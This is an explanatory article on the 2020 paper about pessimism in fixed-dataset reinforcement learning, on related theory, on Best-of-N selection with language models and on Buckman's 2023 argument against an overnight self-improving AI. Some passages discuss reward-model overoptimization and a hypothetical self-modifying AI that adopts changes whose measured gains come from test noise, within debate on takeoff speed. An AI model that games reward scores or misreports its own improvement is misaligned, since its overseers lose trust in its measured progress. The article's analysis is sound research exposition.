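# Jacob Buckman on learning from fixed datasets and the limits of self-improving AI

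## Why learning from a fixed dataset leads to overrated choices

Jacob Buckman is a machine learning researcher and co-founder of Manifest AI, a lab that works on models able to handle very long inputs. Deep Tech Week's *Jacob Buckman*, a speaker biography, also lists time at Google Brain and doctoral work at McGill University. In April 2023, Buckman published an essay arguing that current methods will not lead to an overnight explosion of machine intelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its abilities to improve itself or its successor. Earlier, in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) had worked out what goes wrong when a program must choose how to act using only existing data. The paper does not discuss self-improving AI, but one can read it as a small, exact model of a worry that people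 still debate, most recently in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

### Learning by trial and learning from records

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act for reward. The program starts in some situation, called a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. In a video game, the state is roughly what is on the screen, the actions are button presses, and the reward is the points scored. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

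The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as Buckman and colleagues assume, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Because a policy's return varies by chance, the goal is to maximise its average return. The suboptimality of a policy is the difference between the best possible policy's average return and its own.

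Usually the program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, sees what happens and adjusts. Sometimes it tries an action mainly for the information, which is called exploration. But experimenting is not always safe or practical. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson gives the example of a program that sets doses in intensive care and could harm patients while it experiments. Experimenting with a robot arm takes time and hardware, nobody can undo a bad financial decision, and sometimes the environment that produced the data no longer exists.

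In such cases, only a dataset remains. Each record contains a state, the action someone took there, the reward that followed and the next state. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from this dataset alone, without being able to try anything new. Buckman and colleagues prefer the more literal name "fixed-dataset policy optimization".

The difference matters most when an estimate is wrong. Suppose a program overrates an action, predicting a higher return than the action would bring. A program that learns by trial will take the action, get a lower reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. Offline, no new data will arrive to correct the error, as Stanford University's course notes *Offline Reinforcement Learning* point out. The paper's setting also requires the program to commit to one policy and stick with it. Ni, in *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*,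 calls this the field's traditional framing and favours treating the learned policy as a starting point that keeps adapting.

### Where the loss comes from

The paper's central inequality applies to any choice based on an estimate, whether or not the problem involves states or rewards.

Let $f(x)$ be the true worth of an option $x$, and $g(x)$ an estimate of that worth. Let $x^*$ be the option with the highest true worth and $x'$ the option with the highest estimate. Somebody who trusts the estimate will choose $x'$ and lose $f(x^*) - f(x')$ compared with the best choice. Buckman and colleagues prove that

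$$f(x^*) - f(x') \;\le\; \inf_x \big\{[f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - g(x)]\big\} \;+\; \sup_x \big\{g(x) - f(x)\big\}.$$

Here "inf" stands for the smallest value that the expression in braces takes over all options, and "sup" for the largest. (With infinitely many options these may be limits that no single option reaches, which changes nothing in the argument.)

The proof takes a few lines. Pick any option $x$ at all, then add and subtract $g(x)$ and $g(x')$:

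$$f(x^*) - f(x') = [f(x^*) - g(x)] + [g(x) - g(x')] + [g(x') - f(x')].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $x'$ has the highest estimate, so dropping it cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The last bracket is the overestimation of the chosen option, which is at most the largest overestimation of any option, so the "sup" can replace it. The resulting bound holds for every $x$, including the one that minimizes $f(x^*) - g(x)$. Adding and subtracting $f(x)$ inside that bracket gives the inequality.

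We can call the part with "inf" the good-choice term and the part with "sup" the overestimation term. The good-choice term is small as long as at least one option is nearly as good as the best and its estimated value is not much too low, even if the estimates for all the other options are far too low. The overestimation term is much harder to keep small, because a single badly overrated option makes it large.

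Errors of the same size do very different amounts of harm depending on their direction. Underrating a bad option does no harm, and underrating a good one does little if another good one is available. But overrating a bad option can make it the top choice.

The inequality is the tightest possible without further assumptions. For example, two options might be worth 0 and 1 but both have an estimated value of 1. If the tie goes to the worthless option, the loss is 1. The good-choice term is 0 and the overestimation term is 1, so both sides of the inequality equal 1.

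### An example with 101 options

Suppose someone has tried one option 1,000 times and received an average reward of 0.8, which is also its true mean. They have also tried each of a hundred other options four times. Each of these pays either 1 or 0, with a true mean of 0.5. Which option should they choose?

A naive algorithm picks the option with the highest estimate and ignores how uncertain the estimate is. Here the estimates are just the recorded averages. Any one of the hundred weaker options has a chance of $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$ of showing four wins out of four. The chance that at least one of them does is

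$$1 - (15/16)^{100} \approx 99.8\%.$$

An option with a perfect record has an estimate of 1, which is higher than 0.8. So the naive algorithm almost always picks an option worth 0.5 and loses 0.3. In the remaining 0.2% of cases, the best of the weaker options has three wins out of four, an estimate of 0.75, so the algorithm chooses correctly.

The inequality gives exactly this loss. Some weaker option has an estimate of 1 and a true worth of 0.5, so the overestimation term is 0.5. The good-choice term is the smallest value of $0.8 - g(x)$, which can be negative and here is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. The two terms sum to 0.3.

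Each of the hundred estimates is fair on its own, because an average of four trials is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest estimate in a long list of noisy ones is very likely to be too high, so picking the option with the highest estimate tends to mean picking an overrated one. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

More data about the good option would not help. Even a million trials of it would leave the chance of a wrong choice at 99.8%. More data about the weaker options would help. With ten trials of each instead of four, the chance that one of them overtakes 0.8 is still about 66%. With twenty trials of each, it falls to about 12%, but that takes 2,000 trials of weaker options. The number of options also matters. With ten weaker options and four trials of each, the naive algorithm would choose wrongly a little less than half the time.

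Buckman and colleagues give a more extreme example with 1,000 actions. One gives a reward of 1 99% of the time, and the dataset holds 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 give that reward 1% of the time, and the dataset holds one trial of each. The chance that all 999 go unrewarded in their single trials is about 4 in 100,000, so the naive algorithm nearly always chooses an action with an expected reward of 0.01 over one with 0.99.

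### From options to policies

According to the paper, the example of a thousand actions with one trial each is realistic because the options in a world with many states are policies. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, so with $|A|$ actions available in each of $|S|$ states, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. The paper's small test grid has 64 squares and four moves, which makes $4^{64}$ policies, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, too many for any dataset to hold even one trial of each.

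That number somewhat exaggerates the problem, because policies overlap. A record of moving left from a certain square is relevant to every policy that moves left there, and the grid has only 256 pairs of a state and an action. With plenty of records for all 256, one could accurately estimate the return of every policy. Outside toy problems, however, there are far too many states to visit. Data also tend to come from one policy or a few similar ones, such as the habits of a human expert, in which case even a huge dataset leaves most pairs without any records. A program that generalises well may still be able to infer something about an action from records of other actions, as Buckman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

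Overlap also spreads errors. The naive method for policies takes the records at face value. It builds a model of the world by averaging the recorded rewards for each pair and counting how often each next state followed, then finds the policy with the highest return in that model. The estimated value of a state is the average recorded reward there plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of whatever comes next, so if one rarely visited state is overestimated, every state that leads to it is overestimated too. Jamieson describes the result as a "phantom" high reward. The chosen policy detours through a state that the data barely cover, because two or three lucky records made its reward look high.

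According to Buckman and colleagues, nearly all existing deep reinforcement learning methods become naive in this sense once they stop receiving new data. One example is DQN, the algorithm known for learning to play Atari games.

### The bound for naive algorithms

To turn the inequality into a guarantee, one needs a measure of how wrong an estimated return could be. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true return of a policy $\pi$, and let $u(\pi)$ be an error margin computed from the dataset. The margin has to be wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated return of every policy lies within $u(\pi)$ of the true one. Underestimation and overestimation are then both at most $u(\pi)$. Putting that into the inequality, with policies as the options, gives the paper's bound for the policy $\hat\pi$ that a naive algorithm picks:

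$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \inf_\pi \big\{[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] + u(\pi)\big\} \;+\; \sup_\pi u(\pi).$$

The left-hand side is the suboptimality. Inside the braces, $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$ is how far a policy falls short of the best one, and $u(\pi)$ is how uncertain we are about that policy given the data. Expert demonstrations make that sum small because the expert's policy is both good and well recorded. The final term is the error margin of the most uncertain policy in the set. Expert demonstrations hardly reduce this term. For example, a careful driver's data don't include what happens after steering into a wall, so the estimate for doing so could be anything.

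The margin itself comes from a standard result on averages, Hoeffding's inequality. For a pair with $n$ records, the error in a single step of the calculation is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and never more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Four times the records halve it. To get $u(\pi)$, one adds up these errors over the states and actions that the policy would meet, with the usual discount for later steps.

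The resulting numbers are too loose to take literally. On the 64-square grid with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and with equal data everywhere, the formula needs about 46,000 records of each of the 256 pairs before it improves on the trivial fact that no estimate can be off by more than 100. The paper mentions several ways to tighten the margins. The form of the bound still applies in practice, in particular its dependence on every policy.

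A large bound doesn't by itself mean a large loss, because a bound only limits how bad things can get. But Buckman and colleagues argue that on real problems, naive algorithms will tend to do about as badly as the bound allows. They picture policies as a pyramid, with a huge number of bad ones at the bottom and a few good ones at the top. If the dataset also covers most policies poorly, some will be heavily overrated, and the algorithm will choose one of those. It will probably be a bad one, because most policies are bad. This argument is informal and depends on both assumptions. To support it, the paper cites several earlier studies that found overestimation on standard benchmarks, usually together with poor performance.

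Jamieson proves a less sweeping bound for problems with a fixed number of steps and at least one record of every pair. The loss of the naive policy is at most twice the error margins along the path of the best policy, plus twice the margins along the path of the policy the algorithm picked. The bound doesn't depend on other policies. This fits the proof above, where only the overestimation of $x'$ mattered until the "sup" replaced it. So data about every policy are sufficient for a naive algorithm to do well, but not strictly necessary. This helps less in practice because nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will pick, and it tends to favor choices where the errors are large.

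A dataset's coverage of a policy is how well it represents the situations the policy would encounter and the actions it would take. Jiang and Xie (2025) distinguish "all-policy" from "single-policy" coverage in their survey of the theory, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. The guarantee for naive algorithms depends on all-policy coverage, while pessimistic algorithms, which lower a policy's estimated value to account for uncertainty, need good coverage of only one good policy.

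## What pessimism guarantees, and what the experiments showed

A dataset rules out some possible worlds but leaves many others open. The pessimism principle is to choose the policy whose worst case across those remaining worlds is best. Buckman and colleagues present it as the counterpart of a familiar rule for exploration, which is to choose the policy whose best case is best. They don't claim the idea is new, but they explain why it works when no more data will come and compare two ways to build it into an algorithm.

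### Lower bounds for the 101 options

In the example with 101 options, being pessimistic means ranking each option by the lowest worth that its record makes plausible. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the error margins. For all 101 estimates to lie within their margins at once with 95% probability, an option with $n$ trials needs a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 101/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 4040}{2n}}.$$

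After 1,000 trials the margin is about 0.064, so the option with an average of 0.8 has a lower bound of about 0.74. After four trials the margin is about 1.02, so even an option that won all four has a lower bound just below zero. The pessimistic algorithm therefore picks the well-tried option and loses nothing, whereas the naive algorithm lost 0.3. A weaker option would need 60 wins in 60 trials to overtake the well-tried one, and the chance of that is about one in $10^{18}$.

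The drawback of this safety is that a pessimistic algorithm can miss a good option. If one of the rarely tried options were really worth 0.95, the algorithm would still not choose it, because no result of four trials can lift its lower bound above zero.

The penalty works only because it differs between options. Subtracting 1 from every estimate would make them all pessimistic without changing their ranking.

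### Penalising uncertainty

When there are many states, an "uncertainty-aware" algorithm (the paper's term) estimates values as the naive method does but subtracts $\alpha$ times the error margin at each step. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (naive) to 1 (fully pessimistic). The penalties add up along a policy's path, lowering the policy's estimated return by $\alpha u(\pi)$.

The bound follows from the general inequality for choices based on estimates. The naive estimate is wrong by at most $u(\pi)$ in either direction. After the subtraction, it can be too high by at most $(1-\alpha)u(\pi)$ and too low by at most $(1+\alpha)u(\pi)$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

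$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \inf_\pi \big\{[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] + (1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\big\} \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sup_\pi u(\pi).$$

This is the naive bound when $\alpha = 0$, and when $\alpha = 1$ the last term, which depends on the most uncertain policy, disappears. The bound is then small as long as one good policy has a small error margin, even if the data contain little information about the others. For the 101 options, the fully pessimistic bound limits the loss to twice 0.064, or about 0.13. The naive bound is more than 1, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

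The bound from Buckman and colleagues always gives its best guarantee at $\alpha = 1$, because no policy's margin exceeds the largest one and so raising $\alpha$ can never increase the right-hand side. They remark that the best weight generally lies between the extremes, but the case for a smaller weight is practical and doesn't come from the bound. The margins are far wider than typical errors, so a fraction of the penalty is often enough. In the example, any $\alpha$ above about 0.21 is enough to beat a perfect record of four wins.

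The penalty can also favour policies that act partly at random. Suppose a dataset has two records for each of two actions in a state. One of the paper's margins is about 30% smaller for an even mix of the two actions than for either action alone, because their errors partly cancel.

### Penalising departure from the records

The paper's other family, the proximal algorithms, penalises a policy for behaving differently from whoever produced the data. At each state, one compares the policy's action probabilities with the frequencies in the records. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two always agree and 1 if they never take the same action. The penalty for the state is $\alpha$ times this distance divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. Writing $p(\pi)$ for the discounted total along the policy's path, before multiplying by $\alpha$, the bound is

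$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \inf_\pi \big\{[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] + u(\pi) + \alpha\,p(\pi)\big\} \;+\; \sup_\pi \big\{u(\pi) - \alpha\,p(\pi)\big\}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ again shrinks the last term. At $\alpha = 1$ that term is at most the error margin of the recorded behaviour. The paper describes it as never positive at that point, but the recorded behaviour has an error margin even though it incurs no penalty. In the other term, however, any good policy that differs much from the records incurs a huge penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, while the highest possible return is 100. From $\alpha = 0.01$ upwards, the algorithm just imitates the data.

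Buckman and colleagues rank the uncertainty-aware family higher because they can derive the proximal penalty from the uncertainty penalty by replacing the error margin for every step with the largest possible error, $1/(1-\gamma)$. A proximal algorithm therefore penalizes a departure from usual behavior equally whether the dataset holds no records of the alternative or a million.

This matters most as the dataset grows. Suppose somebody acts at random on a small grid for long enough to record every move from every square thousands of times. The error margins shrink towards zero, and an uncertainty-aware algorithm approaches the best policy. A proximal algorithm still penalises every departure from random behaviour, so it may never reach that policy. One could lower $\alpha$ as the dataset grows, but according to the paper, a principled schedule would need a measure of uncertainty, and anyone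 who has one may as well use it directly.

The ranking compares guarantees, though, and a tighter guarantee doesn't ensure a better result on every dataset. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021) also distinguish the two families in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and warn that overestimating uncertainty produces policies too cautious to perform well.

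### The grid and the four games

The paper's first experiments used the grid of 64 squares and four moves. Each move from each square gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, 75% on average, and otherwise nothing. One time in five, the program moved in a random direction. The discount was 0.99. Buckman and colleagues ran four algorithms: pure imitation of the data, the naive algorithm, and one from each of the two pessimistic families.

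In one experiment, the dataset always held 2,000 records, about eight per pair, and the policy that collected them varied from completely random to optimal. In the other, the collecting policy mixed optimal and random moves equally, and the dataset grew from one record to 200,000. The paper averages the results over 1,000 trials and plots them as curves, without tabulating scores.

The results matched the theory's predictions. Imitation did well only when the policy that collected the data did. The naive algorithm did well on random data, which reach every part of the grid, and badly on data from a nearly deterministic expert. As the dataset grew, the naive and uncertainty-aware algorithms both approached the optimum, while the proximal algorithm levelled off somewhat above imitation. The uncertainty-aware algorithm did best overall.

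The second set of experiments used neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a suite of simplified Atari games. Each dataset held 500,000 records, collected by policies that ranged from near-optimal to random. Buckman and colleagues compared imitation, the naive algorithm and a proximal algorithm with $\alpha = 0.25$, with only three trials per setting. The proximal algorithm copied near-optimal data and improved somewhat on more random data. In Freeway it barely beat imitation, even though the naive algorithm was nearly optimal on data of intermediate randomness.

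Buckman and his co-authors did not run an uncertainty-aware algorithm on the games, because nobody knew how to compute its penalty for a neural network. On the grid, the number of records for a pair determines the error margin. A network generalises, so training it on one state changes its predictions for others, and the count no longer measures how wrong an estimate might be. Some earlier methods used the disagreement among several networks instead, which Buckman and his co-authors consider poorly grounded in theory. Their advice to move on from proximal algorithms therefore rests on the mathematics and the experiments on one small grid.

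The experiments have other limits. Buckman and colleagues left the constants that the theorems require out of the penalties and chose $\alpha$ by hand, so the experiments test whether penalties of roughly this shape help, not whether the guarantees hold. They also rule out choosing $\alpha$ by trying out policies for real offline problems, since that means collecting new information. During training, the networks' performance swung wildly from one update to the next, and few runs came close to converging.

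### Is pessimism the best anyone can do?

A guarantee for pessimism leaves open whether some other method could do better. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, took up that question for problems with a fixed number of steps $H$. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts an error margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the estimated value of each action $a$ in each state $s$ at step $h$. With high probability, the loss is at most

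$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

twice the margins that the best policy would meet on its way. The algorithm doesn't need to know which policy that is. Poor data about everything off the best policy's path do no harm, and the chosen policy can be better than the one that collected the data.

Jin and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any algorithm can do when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a dataset on which its average loss, relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path, is at least a fixed constant. Pessimism matches this limit up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Jin and colleagues describe the result as a complement to the earlier paper, showing that pessimism is optimal as well as important.

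Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied how the answer depends on who collected the data. Their measure of coverage, $C^*$, is the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state-action pair more often than the dataset does. It equals 1 for data from a perfect expert and rises as the data stray from what the best policy would do. With a single state and $N$ records, the loss of a pessimistic algorithm shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. Picking the option with the best average has no such guarantee, because however large $N$ is, there is a two-option problem in which it loses nearly 0.3.

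Their results also show that pessimism is not always the best choice. If more than half the records are of the best option, one can ignore the rewards and pick whichever option appears most often. When two thirds of the records are of the best option, 100 records bring this rule's expected loss below 0.003. No single setting of the pessimistic penalty is optimal both for such data and for more mixed data. But in problems with at least two situations and one decision in each, pessimism adapts to either kind of data even when $C^*$ is unknown. Its loss on near-expert data there falls like $1/N$, so quadrupling the number of records cuts the loss to about a quarter instead of a half.

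The main objection comes from Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They considered problems with a single state and a family of rules that add a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each option's average, where $n is the number of times that option was tried. A negative multiple makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it naive, and a positive one makes it optimistic, favoring options with few trials. By the minimax standard, which judges a rule by its loss on the hardest problem, all these rules are optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided the multiple isn't too large.

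The standard compares rules only on the hardest problem, where the best option may be among those with hardly any trials. No rule can do well there. The example with 101 options is an easier problem, so the standard ignores how the rules compare on it. Xiao and colleagues then tried a stricter standard, asking whether one rule could come within a constant factor of the best reasonable rule on every problem. They found that none can, because for any rule there are problems where it loses arbitrarily many times more than another would. They say this challenges the optimality claims of both Buckman and colleagues and Jin and colleagues.

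It undermines the step from "pessimism has a good guarantee" to "pessimism is the right choice", though the bounds themselves remain true. That step requires a view about which problems are likely or which matter most.

Xiao and colleagues offer some support for pessimism on both counts. Pessimism does well when the data cover at least one good option. Optimism needs data covering every option worse than some good one, which is an unusual way to collect data. If a random subset of the options is well tried and the rest have one trial each, the pessimistic rule has a better bound than the optimistic one in nearly every case once there are many options. With one well-tried option out of 101, it has the better bound in at least 99% of cases. With only two options, that share may be as low as half. Their simulations, which measured actual losses, showed the same trend. Real problems have many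 more than 101 policies, so these results favour pessimism, although they measure how often a rule wins and not by how much.

Their other argument divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, even for somebody who knows which option it is. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a slowly growing factor, while the naive and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. Jin and colleagues measure loss in a similar way, which explains how both papers can be right. An algorithm therefore has to do well when the data are informative about the best option, and its losses count for less when they aren't. That is reasonable for data collected by competent people, but if everyone who produced the records missed the best option, pessimism will miss it too.

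### Pessimism for language models

Best-of-N sampling from language models has a version of the same problem. A model writes $N$ answers to a question, a reward model, trained to judge quality, scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. This is the naive algorithm with answers as the options. The chance that one of the answers is bad but has a mistakenly high score grows with $N$.

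Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this can outweigh the benefit of having more answers to choose from. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers, and $C$ a measure of how well those answers cover the good ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

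The first part falls as $N$ grows, because a good answer is more likely to be in the sample. The second part rises, and on some problems the loss provably grows this way. The pessimistic method balances a high expected score against a penalty for moving too far from the model's usual distribution of answers. With the right weight, its loss is at most about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which no algorithm can improve on by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Extra samples don't worsen this guarantee. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

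Under the 2020 classification, this would be a proximal method. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make the familiar objection that it penalises all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They instead train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and subtract a penalty from each answer's score based on the network's prediction error. When the error is large, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable.

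Yu and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each is chosen from 512 candidates.

| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the score | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

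Subtracting the penalty improved results on all three benchmarks. On two of them, however, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked even better. That approach is closer to imitation than to weighing value against uncertainty. The penalty is a useful warning signal for neural networks, but it doesn't provide the guaranteed error margin that Buckman and colleagues lacked in 2020. The supporting theorem covers only a simplified linear setting.

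## From limited data to doubts about rapid self-improvement

Pessimism suits a learner that must choose once from a fixed dataset, but one that can keep trying things should often be optimistic instead. How well a machine can do that directly affects whether it could improve itself quickly.

### Optimism for learners that can try again

The best-known rule for exploration is optimism under uncertainty, which means choosing the option with the highest plausible value given the data so far. Buckman and colleagues call this the "symmetric opposite" of pessimism and note that the mathematics is nearly identical. An optimistic algorithm adds the error margin to each estimate instead of subtracting it.

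In the example with 101 options, the well-tried option has an average of 0.8 and a margin of 0.064, so its upper bound is about 0.86. After four trials, the margin is 1.02. Whether an option won or lost all four, its upper bound is above 1, which in practice means 1 because no reward is higher. The optimistic learner will therefore try every one of the hundred weaker options before it returns to the well-tried one.

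That would be reckless for a single choice. But each trial narrows the margin, so an option whose average stays near 0.5 has an upper bound below 0.86 after about 32 trials. A hundred such options need about 2,800 new trials, and at an average loss of 0.3 per trial, the total loss is about 840. The learner then settles on the option that the pessimist picked at the start.

The 840 lost to searching reduces the risk of missing a better option. Suppose one of the hundred is actually worth 0.95. The pessimist never finds it. A learner that gives each rarely tried option 28 more trials will almost certainly find it, losing about 830 in the process. Every later choice then yields 0.15 more than the well-tried option would, so the learner makes up the loss after about 5,500 choices. Searching therefore makes sense for someone with a million choices ahead, but not for someone with ten.

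Being able to try again also changes which errors last. Overrating an option, the main danger offline, now corrects itself. But a learner that underrates a good option stops taking it and gets no new data about it, so the mistake can persist indefinitely.

One can use both rules at once. For example, a hospital may test an unproven drug in a trial while still prescribing the proven one to its other patients.

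With 101 options, a learner can try them all. Exploration gets hard when a reward comes only after a long run of correct actions. For example, suppose a lock has 20 dials, each with four positions. The learner sets them in order, a wrong setting sends it back to the first dial, and the only reward comes after the twentieth correct setting. Random settings open the lock about once in $4^{20}$ runs, or 1.1 trillion. A learner that remembers the wrong settings for each dial and never repeats them needs at most 61 runs, because there are only 60 wrong settings.

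That method works only if the learner meets the same dial again. In research, the same situation seldom comes up twice, so the learner has to use experience of other situations to judge which experiment is likely to be informative. *You Can't Skip Exploration*, an essay on AI development, pairs exploration with research taste, which is roughly a sense of which experiments are worth running.

### The argument of April 2023

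Buckman published "We Aren't Close To Creating A Rapidly Self-Improving AI" in the personal newsletter *As Clay Awakens* on 26 April 2023. The conclusion is in the subtitle: "The current paradigm will not lead to an overnight superintelligence explosion." The following steps are a reconstruction of the reasoning, which the essay may put differently.

1. Given enough good data for a task, current methods can produce a system that matches the best humans at it.
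2. People build the good datasets.
3. Nobody knows how to build them automatically.
4. Building them automatically would require solving exploration.
5. So a rapid ascent, which would need good data faster than people can supply it, requires a further breakthrough.

Somebody who accepts this view can still expect machines to equal the best surgeon, programmer or physicist, as long as people assemble the data. But they must reject the idea that the process could outpace those people.

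A step that depends on people would limit how much AI could speed up its own development. Suppose each new generation of AI takes six months, and people spend two of those months building data. If AI then does everything else a hundred times faster, a generation still takes 2.04 months, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of less than three. In general, if people's work takes up a fraction $h$ of the original cycle and can't be hurried, the speed-up can't exceed $1/h$, so an overnight explosion would need $h$ to be close to zero.

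The same reasoning reconciles the essay with an earlier one. On 7 September 2022, Buckman had published "Recursively Self-Improving AI Is Already Here", a title that seems to contradict the later one. But the later title denies only *rapid* self-improvement. If programmers use AI tools to build the next generation of AI tools, AI is already contributing to its own improvement, at a pace that the programmers set. (A third essay, "I'm Not Worried About An AI Apocalypse", followed on 22 May 2023. Its subtitle announces an opinion piece on risks to humanity, a wider subject than data.)

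One weak point in the reconstructed argument is the word "good". It could make the claim about matching humans impossible to refute, because one can blame any failure on bad data. "Good" needs a definition that doesn't refer to the result. One candidate is coverage, which counts data as good if they represent at least one excellent way of doing the task.

Another assumption in this argument is that rapid self-improvement requires new data. A better learning method might get more out of existing data. Using a method that needed only a tenth as many examples would be like having ten times as much data. That would help where data are scarce, but it couldn't supply a fact about the world that no record contains or implies.

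A more awkward problem is that building datasets is also a task people do. If current methods can match the best humans at any task given enough good data, they should be able to match them at building datasets. People's share of the cycle could then shrink towards zero without a breakthrough.

A defender of the argument could reply that records of this particular work are scarce. Few researchers write down which datasets they considered, why they rejected most of them and what would have happened had they chosen differently, and finding out what would have happened may take a whole training run. That is a fair reply, but AI companies can work on this shortage. Meta's *Autodata*, for instance, trains AI agents to build training data. A defender could also reply that the best dataset builders succeed by trying what nobody has tried, and that a system trained on their past choices would learn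 those choices but not how to make new ones. This makes exploration an exception to the claim that current methods can match people at anything. The exception may be real, but it needs its own argument.

To speed up its own development, a system might only need to become very good at AI research, where experiments run on computers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes a phase in which skill at AI research rises very fast inside a data centre, while skill at tasks unlike AI research may rise much more slowly.

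In Astral Codex Ten's *Links for May 2023* (2023), Scott Alexander replied in one line that "we 'weren't close' to creating GPT-4 five years ago" either. He doesn't dispute any of the premises. He questions the step from "we don't know how" to "it won't happen soon", and he has a point, since nobody knows when a missing breakthrough will come. But the comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4 came largely from scaling up a type of neural network published in 2017, whereas Buckman argues that scaling up existing methods won't be enough. Alexander's list also links to a post on how even a "slow" takeoff can be very fast, so ruling out an overnight explosion doesn't rule out one that takes two years.

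### What the 2020 paper lends to the argument

The essays' titles and subtitles don't mention the 2020 paper, so reading the paper as support for the essays is an interpretation. It fits some parts of their argument better than others.

The bound for pessimistic algorithms has a consequence that resembles the claim about matching the best humans. Let $\pi_h$ be the policy of the best human in the records. The bound holds for every policy inside its braces, so it holds for $\pi_h$. The best possible return then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

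$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_h) - 2u(\pi_h).$$

If the records cover the human's behavior well, the error margin $u(\pi_h)$ is small, and the algorithm does about as well as the human or better. Language models don't run this algorithm, so for them the inequality is only an analogy.

The theorem also gives only a lower bound on how well a learner will do, and the case against rapid self-improvement needs an upper bound. Nothing in the theorem limits a learner to the human level. Suppose a job has two stages and two workers have done it. Worker A scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.5 in the second, while worker B scores 0.5 and then 0.9, so each totals 1.4. If the second stage starts from the same situation whoever did the first, a learner with plenty of records of both workers can do the first stage like A and the second like B. It would total 1.8, beating both workers without trying anything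 new. Pure imitation can't do this, as Buckman and colleagues point out, because it never improves on the behaviour in the data.

But the gain comes only once, because applying the same method to the same records again produces the same policy. To get past 1.8, the learner needs records of a way of doing one of the stages that neither worker used. The error margin for an action with no records stays at its maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, however much data there is about everything else, so somebody has to try the action. This is the theory's best support for the fourth step of the reconstruction, which ties better data to exploration.

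An optimistic learner needs the same error margins that Buckman and colleagues lacked for neural networks. Reliable margins would make a network safer to use on fixed data and help a learner choose what to try next.

The tendency to overrate uncertain options also carries over. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to its own design, tests each one and adopts whichever scores best. If none of the changes has any effect, and each test result has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point, the adopted change will still appear to add about 3.2 points. After ten rounds, the measured gains would total about 32 points, even though the system had not improved.

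Testing each winner again would expose the mistake, but that requires new data. Overrating the winners also doesn't necessarily prevent progress. Suppose the real effects of the changes average zero and vary as much as the random error in the tests. The winner then appears to gain about 4.6 points but really gains about 2.3, so the system still improves. The 2020 paper predicted that naive algorithms would fail badly on real problems, partly on the assumption that most policies are bad. Whether most changes to an AI system are harmful, useless or mildly helpful depends on facts about AI systems that the theorem doesn't cover.

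### What the theorems leave open

The paper's bounds are so loose partly because they don't account for generalisation. The margins for the grid depend only on counts, so an action that nobody took in a given square could have any value, even if it worked the same way in every neighbouring square. By that standard, somebody who has seen a million correct additions knows nothing about the next sum. Neural networks are useful because they often get the next sum right. The theory doesn't establish how far they can generalise, so it can't show that a system trained on human data will fail at what humans haven't done.

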